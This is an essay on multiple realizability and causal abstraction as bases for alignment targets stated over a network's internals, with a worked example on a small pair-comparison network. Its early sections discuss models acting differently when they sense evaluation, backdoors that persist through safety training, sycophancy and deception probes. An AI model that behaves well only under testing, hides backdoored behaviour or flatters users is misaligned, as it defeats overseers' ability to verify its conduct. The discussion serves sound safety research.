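# Multiple realizability and the level of abstraction for alignment targets defined over internal mechanisms

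## Targets stated over a system's internal workings

An alignment target is the condition an AI system has to meet to count as aligned. It can be narrow, such as "never reveal a user's password", or very broad, such as "do what the user intends". Most targets in use concern behaviour, meaning what a system outputs for a given input. A target can also concern the computation that produces the output, but such a target is harder to state, mainly because very different computations can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and they call each mechanism that produces a given function a realizer of that function. A target written in terms of one realizer does not apply to the others, so the target has to be stated at some level of description above the particular mechanism, and choosing that level is difficult.

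The word "alignment" can refer to targets of either sort. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to specify what must be aligned and which properties it must have. They find three common answers in the machine-learning literature. Some researchers want locally measurable behaviour to match the developer's intentions. Others hold deployed systems, in their social setting, to an outside normative standard. A third group, worried about an AI takeover, focuses on the system's optimization target, the state of affairs it works to bring about, because a capable system would have an incentive to hide that target until nobody could interfere.

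Alignment targets can be stated over a system's outputs (behaviour-based targets) or over its internal computation (mechanism-based targets). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

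Somebody has to fix the target in advance, whichever sort it is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if any bad outcome counts as misalignment after the fact, the word just means failure in general and nobody can test for it. Mechanism-based targets run a similar risk, because a researcher who finds some structure in a network and then declares that it was the target all along has not tested anything.

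The example used from here on is the requirement that a system's answers depend on what it computes to be true, not on what it computes the listener wants to hear. This requirement guards against sycophancy, which the Singapore Consensus illustrates with models that affirm and reinforce users' harmful beliefs. A behaviour-based version might require the system to give true answers to some set of questions, including ones where the user has made a preference clear. The mechanism-based version concerns which internal computations produce the answers.

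### Same answers, different reasons

Two systems could answer every question in such a set correctly even if one works out what is true and the other works out what the questioner would approve of, as long as the people who wrote the questions approve of true answers. The systems would answer differently if someone with an unsound business plan badly wanted to hear that it was sound, because the second system would tell him that it was.

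Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of this worry. Call any finite testing procedure an evaluation regime, E. An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how the system behaves in every possible interaction, tested or not. Each hypothesis yields a probability distribution P_θ over the data that testers could collect under E. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if

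P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that E could yield,

and a hypothesis is verifiable under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. This is a question of identifiability, the property that the evidence and the criteria in use single out one explanation.

Suppose that a system's behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries some information about whether a test is going on (formally, the mutual information I(Z; E) is above zero). The signal can be weak, such as a regularity in how testers phrase their prompts. Santos-Grueiro shows that if testing is finite and policies are flexible enough to vary their behaviour with Z, good behaviour in tests shows only that a system belongs to a class of systems that all comply when tested, not which member of the class it is. The result holds whether the dependence on Z is strategic or an accident of overfitting, because the two look the same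 during testing.

Any finite set of observations leaves some cases untested. Engineers can still certify a bridge because it carries loads the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so the tested loads are a fair guide to the rest. For some current AI systems, tested behavior is already a doubtful guide to untested behavior. According to the Singapore Consensus, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, often said that it was probably being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

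More training on behaviour does not reliably close the gap either. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites 2024 experiments on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and they persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of losing it.

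Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling such systems apart requires information beyond their inputs and outputs, such as internal signals. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) goes further and claims that correcting behaviour works at the wrong level of abstraction. It compares this approach to a society in which citizens behave well only while the police are watching, and argues that alignment has to be a property of a system's internal organization.

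This case against behavioural evidence seems too strong. *Functional Emotion Without Character* also argues that alignment should reach the internal dynamics behind behaviour, yet grants that no claim about internal character can rescue a system that repeatedly causes harm. Behaviour is evidence about mechanism too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) agrees that success at a task does not show how a system does it, but points out that careful studies of edge cases and patterns of breakdown can narrow down the possible mechanisms. A mechanism-based target is therefore best treated as an addition to behavioural tests. Even then, "internal organization" does not yet specify anything an engineer could check, because every network is organized at many levels of detail.

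### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of many units arranged in layers. A typical unit takes numbers from units in an earlier layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is a single number, called the unit's activation on that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

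The activations of a layer with n units form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each unit. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations on some input are 3 and 1. The direction (0.6, 0.8) weights the first unit by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, so the input's value along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

Directions matter because single units are often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one unit that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a network encodes more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction, with the directions almost at right angles to each other. The properties then interfere a little, which the network can tolerate if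 only a few of them are present at once.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network encodes, often as a direction in its activation space. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use the word both for the direction (which philosophers call the vehicle) and for the property it represents (the content). Targets are better stated in terms of the property, because two networks could encode the same property along quite different directions, and a target that specified only one network's direction would be useless for the other.

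A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability search for features and circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field with a focus on safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they say they are unsure whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

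### Many circuits for one behaviour, many ends for one circuit

The honesty requirement fails in two ways if we write it over internals in the obvious way, which is to find the circuit behind truthful answers in some well-behaved model and require every other model to have it.

Different circuits in a network can produce the same behaviour, just as two people can give the same correct directions to the station, one by picturing a map and the other by reciting a memorised list of turns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the inputs to a circuit-finding algorithm, it returned structurally distinct circuits that carried out the same function. The paper compares this with degeneracy in biology, where different structures do the same job.

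Such variants are also easy to construct on purpose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to do this by fixing the network's architecture, the high-level account of what it computes, and the matching between the two, then varying the weights. Many different circuits fit the same account. One circuit can also fit several accounts, so the paper compares whole families of circuits instead of single ones.

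A mechanism-based target has to ignore some of these differences and register others. If two networks follow the same procedure with different weights, an honesty requirement should pass both or fail both. If one network bases its answers on the facts and the other on what the listener is likely to approve of, the requirement should separate them, even where their answers agree. A target defined too close to the circuit rejects honest systems for being built differently, while one so abstract that only the answers count accepts the flattering system too. In the station example, closing a street reveals the difference, because the person with the map can find another route and the person with the list cannot.

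A target defined over circuits can also fail because one circuit can serve many ends. A circuit that computes what a listener wants to hear, for example, could help a system flatter people or pitch an explanation at the right level for a beginner. A target that bans the circuit would also take away the system's tact. Requiring a circuit that tracks the truth is no safer, because a system also has to track the truth to lie competently.

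This problem has already come up in work on detecting deception. Researchers train probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations, and hope that a probe trained on deceptive answers responds to an intent to deceive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) sets up stress tests for such probes in which the model produces falsehoods without intending to deceive anyone, such as when it speaks sarcastically, plays a medieval peasant with a peasant's knowledge, or translates a deceptive line from fiction. A probe that also responds in these cases probably detects falsehood, which is often harmless, rather than deceit. A target needs to capture how the rest of the system uses a part, and a list of the parts leaves that out.

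### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for choosing a level of abstraction comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision in the 1970s. He held that understanding any information-processing machine means understanding it at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds. The reason it adds, and does not multiply, lies in what shoppers expect of a bill:

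- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying just the something.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves a total of zero.

These conditions together define addition, whatever numerals the machine uses and whatever it is made of.

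The middle level is the procedure, which includes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs and the algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. It could produce the same totals using binary digits and a suitable algorithm.

The bottom level is the physical machinery that performs the procedure. Wires and transistors can perform it, and so can a child with a pencil who adds from right to left and carries digits in the same way.

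The levels constrain each other only loosely. Many procedures can compute the same function, and many machines can run the same procedure, so multiple realizability arises twice. The two people on the way to the station follow different procedures, so they differ at the middle level, while two networks that follow the same procedure with different weights differ only at the level below.

It is less clear where a circuit in a neural network belongs among Marr's three levels. It is more specific than an algorithm, since it involves particular units and weights, but it isn't hardware in the ordinary sense, since the same weights can run on different chips. It fits better in the four-level scheme of Marr's earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which has a level between the algorithm and the hardware for the particular mechanisms to which an algorithm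 is committed. But the chips hardly matter for questions about alignment, so it is simplest to keep three levels and treat a network's particular units and weights as the bottom one.

Marr's scheme lists the possible levels but does not specify which to use. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on whether the purpose is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. If they are right, anyone who writes a mechanism-based target has to justify the choice of level as part of the target, because the network alone does not determine it.

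The cases ahead, from a tiny logic network to large language models, test whether a description more abstract than the circuit can serve as an alignment target. The description has to be precise enough that some networks fail to meet it, including some that behave well. Experimenters also have to be able to check it on a real network by changing the network's internal states and observing the effects. And it should apply to the next model without being redefined, even though that model's circuits will probably be different.

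## The philosophical dispute over one function with many physical bases

Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about what follows when one function has many physical bases, starting with minds and brains. If creatures with very different brains can all be in pain, it is hard to see how pain could be one particular brain state. The dispute matters for alignment targets because both sides had to work out when a general claim about a function holds for every mechanism that performs it.

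### Pain in mammals and octopuses

Identity theorists hold that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, much as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Hilary Putnam objected to this view in 1967, in a paper best known from its reprint, *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argues that an identity theorist has to find a physical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The match also has to be a law of nature, so it must cover any extraterrestrials that feel pain.

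Putnam concedes that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical state for pain too. But identity theorists claim that every mental state is a single physical state, so one counterexample would refute them. Putnam thinks a counterexample is overwhelmingly likely to exist. Hunger in mammals and octopuses, for instance, could easily have different physical bases. An identity theorist could still define "the mammal state or the octopus state" as a single physical state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc.

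He proposes instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its place in the organisation of the whole creature. He models a creature as a probabilistic automaton, which is a set of states and a table. For each combination of current state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so two creatures with the same table can be in the same functional state even if their brains have little in common.

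A developer who requires every honest model to contain one particular circuit faces the identity theorist's problem, because the circuit would have to be present in all honest systems and absent from all dishonest ones, including systems nobody has built yet. A functional target doesn't require a particular circuit, but it has to specify which organisation it requires and what in the network counts as each state. Without those details it will exclude nothing, because, as Putnam notes, one system can fit many machine tables at once and everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description.

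### Money in many forms

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to scientific laws. The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, such as psychology and economics. Many philosophers expected their laws to reduce to physical laws eventually. Suppose that economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. On the strict notion of reduction that Fodor attacks, physicists would need to supply three more laws:

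- S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂, two "bridge laws" that match each economic kind with a physical kind;
- P₁ → P₂, a law of physics that connects the physical kinds.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. A bridge law for this would need a physical description that fits all monetary exchanges. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. The only physical description that covers them all is a long list joined by "or".

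Fodor denies that such a list can appear in a law. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but not a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat, even though that statement is true. He still accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and claims only that the categories of economics need not match those of physics.

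This also explains why laws in the special sciences have exceptions. The economic law holds wherever the physical realizer of S₁ leads to some realizer of S₂. If one unusual realizer of S₁ does not, the economic law fails in that case, although no physical law has failed. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could no longer generalise about money. Fodor prefers to keep the generalisation and explain the exceptions with a lower-level science.

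Accepting exceptions in exchange for a general rule seems reasonable in economics, but less so in alignment. Suppose that systems whose answers depend on what they compute to be true almost never flatter their users, except for those that use one unusual kind of mechanism. A scientist could note the exception and move on, but if a developer's next model happens to use that mechanism, it will flatter people and still meet the alignment target.

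### Jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that mental states have many physical bases. He argues that Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from this, because a kind whose realizers differ enough cannot be used to state laws.

His example is jade, which people once took for a single mineral but which is two, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures. If millions of jade samples were all green, and records then showed that every sample was jadeite, the samples would be strong evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, so "jade is green" would not be well confirmed. Philosophers call such a generalisation not projectible, meaning that observed cases do not support a prediction about the next case as they should for a law.

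Without a restriction like this, evidence would be far too easy to get. Every green emerald is also a green member of the class "emeralds and sapphires". If green emeralds could confirm that everything in that class is green, they would also confirm that sapphires are green.

Kim thinks pain is like jade. Suppose pain has one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, and psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Humans react this way because of how their brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same reaction in Martians. A functionalist might reply that pain is a more abstract property, that of being in some state that plays the role of pain. Kim answers that having one of the physical properties P₁, P₂ or P₃ is the same as having the property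 "P₁ or P₂ or P₃", so the functionalist has only reworded the list. He concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptilian pain, but not a science of pain in general.

An obvious objection is that any kind can be split up this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet nobody doubts that a green African emerald is evidence that other emeralds are green. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are alike in the relevant respects, so they form a single kind. Together, the two answers create a dilemma for anyone who wants to generalise over a function. If its realizers differ causally, findings about one do not apply to the others. If they do not differ, the findings also apply to the others, but only because the realizers were one physical kind all along. Kim argues for the first half at length but only implies the second in his remarks about emeralds.

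The dilemma leaves a rule stated over a functional kind usable for classifying systems, but casts doubt on using it to predict their behavior. Kim allows that "jade" and "pain" express perfectly good concepts, with shared criteria for applying them. Likewise, an honesty requirement could still sort systems into those that meet it and those that do not. But the requirement is worth having because systems that meet it are predicted to keep answering honestly in untested situations, and the dilemma puts that prediction in doubt. By Kim's argument, evidence from ten models with one type of mechanism would not support the prediction for an eleventh model with another type, just as tests on jadeite would not support conclusions about nephrite. Someone who accepted this argument would have to validate the target again for each type of mechanism.

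The argument's weak point is that it treats causal difference as all or nothing. Fodor had already remarked that any two things, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties, and asked why some of these should not support laws. Two realizers can differ in most of their effects and still share the one effect that a given law is about, so whether the argument succeeds depends largely on which differences matter.

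### Which differences count

Early critics mostly granted that mental states have many physical bases and disputed what follows from this. More recently it has become fashionable to attack the premise itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, use the way neuroscientists work as evidence against multiple realizability. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he judged to correspond. Later researchers divided the visual cortex of the macaque monkey into 32 areas and assumed that the findings would generalise to humans. Brain imaging researchers average their data over many people, and if human brains differed as much as defenders of multiple realizability suppose, the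 averages should show very little.

Bechtel and Mundale conclude that the philosophers had described mental states and brain states at different grains, or levels of detail. Putnam uses a coarse grain for mental states, so whatever makes an octopus or a human look for food counts as "hunger", but a fine grain for brains, so any physical difference makes two brain states distinct. If both are described coarsely, humans and octopuses share a mental state and, broadly, a type of brain activity. If both are described finely, the brains differ, but so does the hunger, since the two animals want different foods and look for them in different ways. In this paper and in the longer journal version, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), they add that a claim of sameness means little until someone specifies the purpose of the comparison.

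There are two good objections to this. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on The Brains Blog, ranks psychological properties by grain (vision, colour vision, normal three-colour vision) but doubts that biological properties have a matching scale. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that they rely on comparing humans with macaques, which have corresponding brain areas because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Only traits that evolved separately could show whether the same function tends to get the same mechanism. Similarly, if two AI models come from one developer and have the same architecture and similar training data, a mechanism they share may reveal little about models with a different history.

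The warning about grain is still useful. If we describe behavior with a single word, "honest", but describe circuits by their individual weights, which may number in the thousands, we will find many realizers of honesty. Some of that variety comes from the choice of descriptions. For example, if a developer swaps two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network performs exactly the same computation. It would be odd to count the two versions as different realizers of honesty.

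Lawrence Shapiro proposed a test for such cases in 2000, using corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one both work because they are rigid, and the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork, so he does not count them as two realizations of a corkscrew. A waiter's corkscrew, which uses a single lever, and a winged one, which uses a rack and two pinions, are better candidates because they differ in the parts that pull the cork. According to Man Without Qualities' *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), Shapiro later raised the same doubt about a paper kite and a nylon kite.

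Shapiro and Thomas Polger developed the idea in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their account, two things realize a kind in different ways only if one science groups them together, another separates them, and the features that separate them are among those that make both members of the common kind. The difference must also exceed ordinary variation within that kind. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) gives the example of two watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length, which is not enough to make them different realizations of a watch. The post admits that "sufficiently similar" and "relevantly different" are hard to make precise, but argues that anyone who rejects mind-brain identity because of multiple realization must explain them.

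By these tests, real multiple realization is rarer than Putnam supposed, but it still occurs. The person who reaches the station by picturing a map and the person who does so by reciting a list of turns are an example, because they differ in exactly the features that get them there. We still need a way to establish whether the differences between realizers matter for a given effect.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

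One way to find out is to change the details and see what happens. Philosophers who take this approach are called interventionists, and James Woodward is the most prominent. In their view, X causes Y if an intervention on X that affects Y only through X would change Y under some conditions. An explanation of Y should then show what would have happened to Y if things had been different.

Stephen Yablo's 1992 example of a pigeon shows how this bears on levels of description. The pigeon has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Her trainer shows her a scarlet triangle and she pecks. Both "it was red" and "it was scarlet" are true, but the first better explains why she pecked, because she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "It was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one. Under the requirement Yablo calls proportionality, a cause should include enough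 detail to account for the effect and no more.

Yablo was defending the view that mental states can be causes. He held that a mental state is related to its physical basis roughly as red is to scarlet. If someone would have winced whichever physical basis her pain had, her pain explains the wince better than the particular brain state she was in.

Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance turns the same thought into something that experimenters can test. Let L be the detailed state of a system, let H be a high-level variable whose value depends only on L, so that H = f(L), and let E be some effect. The details are irrelevant to E, conditional on H, if

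P(E | do(L = l)) = P(E | do(L = l′)) whenever f(l) = f(l′),

where "do" means that someone sets L by intervention instead of merely observing it. In words, with the value of H held fixed, changing the details below makes no difference to E. H itself must also make a difference to E, or there would be nothing to explain.

For the pigeon, L is the exact shade. If H is "red or not red", the condition holds, because switching from scarlet to crimson doesn't change H and she pecks either way. If H is "coloured or colourless", the condition fails, because switching from scarlet to blue doesn't change H but she stops pecking. The condition doesn't rule out variables that are too detailed. If H is the exact shade, the condition holds trivially, because L can't vary while H stays fixed. Conditional irrelevance therefore has to be combined with proportionality. Under both, the best description is the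 coarsest one that still determines the effect.

### Total cholesterol

The standard example of a variable that is too coarse comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Doctors observe that patients with high cholesterol tend to get heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They do not know that total cholesterol has two components. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it.

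Spirtes and Scheines invented all the numbers in the table to describe two imaginary worlds. Each risk is a patient's probability of heart disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk in world 1 | Risk in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% | 10% |
| high | low | medium | 10% | 30% |
| low | high | medium | 80% | 30% |
| high | high | high | 30% | 80% |

In world 1, a patient with high total cholesterol has a 30% risk. Two drugs would each bring her total down to medium, one by lowering her LDL, which cuts her risk to 10%, and the other by lowering her HDL, which raises it to 80%. The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore ambiguous, because its effect on her risk depends on whether LDL or HDL is lowered.

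Neither observation nor an ordinary trial would reveal the problem. Spirtes and Scheines suppose that 20% of the population have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. It follows that 12% of people have a medium total because of HDL and 32% have one because of LDL. The average risk among people with a medium total is then

(0.12 × 10% + 0.32 × 80%) / 0.44 ≈ 61%.

This is an accurate statistic about the population, but neither drug would produce it. A randomised trial of one drug would also yield a definite number, and the data would not show that the number depends on which drug the researchers chose. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the range from 10% to 80%, or to answer "can't tell".

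In world 2, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease. The details are conditionally irrelevant, and total cholesterol is an adequate variable for predicting it. But it is adequate only for that effect. Spirtes and Scheines add another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. Even in world 2, setting the total to medium has no definite effect on that disease.

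The same thing could happen inside a language model. Suppose researchers find a quantity in a network that seems to represent "this business plan is sound", but is really the sum of two signals, each 0 or 1. One signal is on when the evidence favours the plan, and the other when the user hopes to hear that the plan is good. If any sum of 1 or more makes the model praise the plan, the sum passes the test of conditional irrelevance for praise, since it does not matter which signal supplied the 1. But if the part of the network that writes warnings about risk uses only the evidence signal, the sum fails the test for warnings. More seriously, the sum combines the evidence with the user's hopes, which an honesty requirement has to keep apart, so a target defined over the sum would pass a model that flatters the user. Whoever writes the target therefore has to specify which effects a variable must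 account for, because a variable can predict one behaviour well and still be useless for the target.

Conditional irrelevance also offers a way out of Kim's dilemma. In world 2, HDL and LDL have quite different effects on other diseases, yet a finding about total cholesterol and heart disease holds for every mixture, so realizers can differ causally and still share a law. But Kim's warning about evidence still applies. Doctors who had seen medium totals only from high HDL could not know whether a medium total from high LDL carried the same risk without producing that mixture by intervention. They would also have no general reason to expect the same risk, because world 2 requires two separate risks to be exactly equal. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax a standard assumption of causal inference because it rules out this kind of coincidence. Training might make such coincidences more common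 in neural networks, since it rewards the right output whatever mechanism produces it, but that has to be checked in each network.

Networks are at least far easier to check than patients or pigeons, because researchers can set any internal value and run the computation again. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the same interventionist view of explanation to networks through causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a network and on a simpler model of it to have matching results.

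## Causal abstraction worked through on a network that compares pairs

With a small enough network, anyone can check by hand whether a simpler model is a causal abstraction of it.

A suitable task comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" if they match within only one. For example, the answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown. According to Geiger and colleagues, humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success.

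The obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

### The procedure as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. Let A₁ and A₂ be the objects in the left pair and A₃ and A₄ those in the right pair, each with the value 0 or 1. The procedure then has three rules:

- B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise.
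- B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 (meaning "yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues draw this model as a circuit of three logic gates. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), neither pair matches, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and the variables that depend on it update accordingly. If we set B₁ to 1 on the same input, B₂ stays at 0 and C becomes 0. In ordinary use, B₁ is never 1 when the left pair differs, so interventions can distinguish two models that give the same answer to every input.

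### When a simple model matches a detailed one

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out what it takes for two causal models to describe the same system at different levels of detail. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. Comparing them requires two translations. The function τ turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and the function ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

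τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i,

where Lᵢ is the detailed model after intervention i, and Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. The left side runs the detailed model and then translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model.

Rubenstein and colleagues use a heated gas as an example. A physicist could in principle work out the new motion of every molecule and calculate the temperature from that, or could reason about temperature directly. If temperature is a good variable for the purpose, both methods give the same answer.

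The function ω must meet two further conditions. Every intervention on the simple model must have at least one counterpart on the detailed model, or the simple model would describe experiments that nobody could carry out. If one intervention includes another, as setting both B₁ and B₂ includes setting B₁ alone, the translation of the first must also include the translation of the second.

Total cholesterol fails the test for every choice of ω, because raising LDL and raising HDL count as one intervention in the simple model but have opposite effects in the detailed one.

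The list of permitted interventions also matters. If experimenters may only choose the inputs, they can check whether B₁ can be read from the network's state, but not whether the network uses B₁ to produce the answer.

Rubenstein and colleagues stated their condition for models with probabilities. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised it in 2019, according to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024). They offered a series of progressively more restrictive definitions, according to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024). In *Causal Abstraction* (2023; journal version 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues dropped the probabilities, which ordinary neural networks do not need, and allowed interventions that rewrite a variable's rule as well as ones that fix its value.

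### A network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for the pair-comparison task, with weights chosen by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit passes its weighted sum through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The units in the first hidden layer are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

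At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is the absolute difference within the left pair, a = |x₁ − x₂|. Likewise, h₃ + h₄ is the absolute difference within the right pair, b = |x₃ − x₄|.

The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. Its first two values add up to |a − b|. The output unit gives those two a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of −0.99, so the output is

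y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive.

If M is the larger of the two differences and m is the smaller, the expression inside the last ReLU simplifies to 0.01M − 1.99m. If exactly one pair matches, m is 0 and the result is positive, which means "no". If both pairs match, the result is 0. If neither matches, the result is negative unless M is at least 199 times m, which is impossible when the inputs are 0 or 1.

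The minus signs on the 0.99 weights are essential. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no". The formula in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version of this network also subtracts both terms.

The table shows the network on two inputs, followed by an experiment that combines them.

| | Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | Input (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) with h₁ and h₂ taken from (1, 1, 0, 0) |
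|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a, b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | −1.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Network's answer | yes | yes | no |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Circuit's answer | yes | yes | no |

The experiment in the last column is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, here (1, 0, 0, 1), but replaces part of its state with the state it would have had on a source input, here (1, 1, 0, 0). The matching experiment on the circuit runs it on the base input but sets B₁ to the value it has on the source input.

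Both inputs get the answer "yes" on their own, but the combination gets "no", because h₁ and h₂ carry the result of comparing the left pair and the rest of the network uses it as the circuit predicts. If they carried only the final answer, moving a "yes" into a run that would have answered "yes" anyway would have changed nothing.

### Grouping the units

The circuit has one variable, B₁, where the network has two units. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern were among the first to define explicitly, allows for this. It assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of units and a rule for reading the variable's value from the group. The groups cannot overlap, and some units may belong to none. If the resulting τ and ω satisfy the condition for an exact transformation, the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

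In this network, B₁ gets h₁ and h₂, B₂ gets h₃ and h₄, and C gets the output unit. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, and 0 if they are not. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any such grouping amounts to three operations, and all three occur here:

- Dropping units. No variable of the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.
- Merging units, as with h₁ and h₂.
- Merging values. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different", although they record which of the two objects had the larger number.

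Merging values is legitimate here because the lost detail doesn't affect the answer once B₁ is fixed, just as the exact shade of red doesn't affect whether the pigeon pecks. With inputs of 0 and 1, each group has three possible states, so the two groups have nine combinations. The output depends only on a and b, and it agrees with the circuit in all nine.

The circuit no longer matches the network in states that no input produces. If someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 5, they are equal, so B₁ should be 1. But the network adds them and gets a = 10. If the right-hand pair matches, the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no", while the circuit gives "yes". *Causal Abstraction* avoids such cases by leaving the reading rule undefined for states that never arise from an input. The circuit also gives no predictions about interventions on the second hidden layer, even though setting those units directly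 could force either answer.

Checking every case soon becomes impractical. In the larger version, each object is one of three shapes and each shape is a pair of numbers. There are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The paper's code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree, but nobody could check every input to a language model this way.

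### Right answers from the wrong pairs

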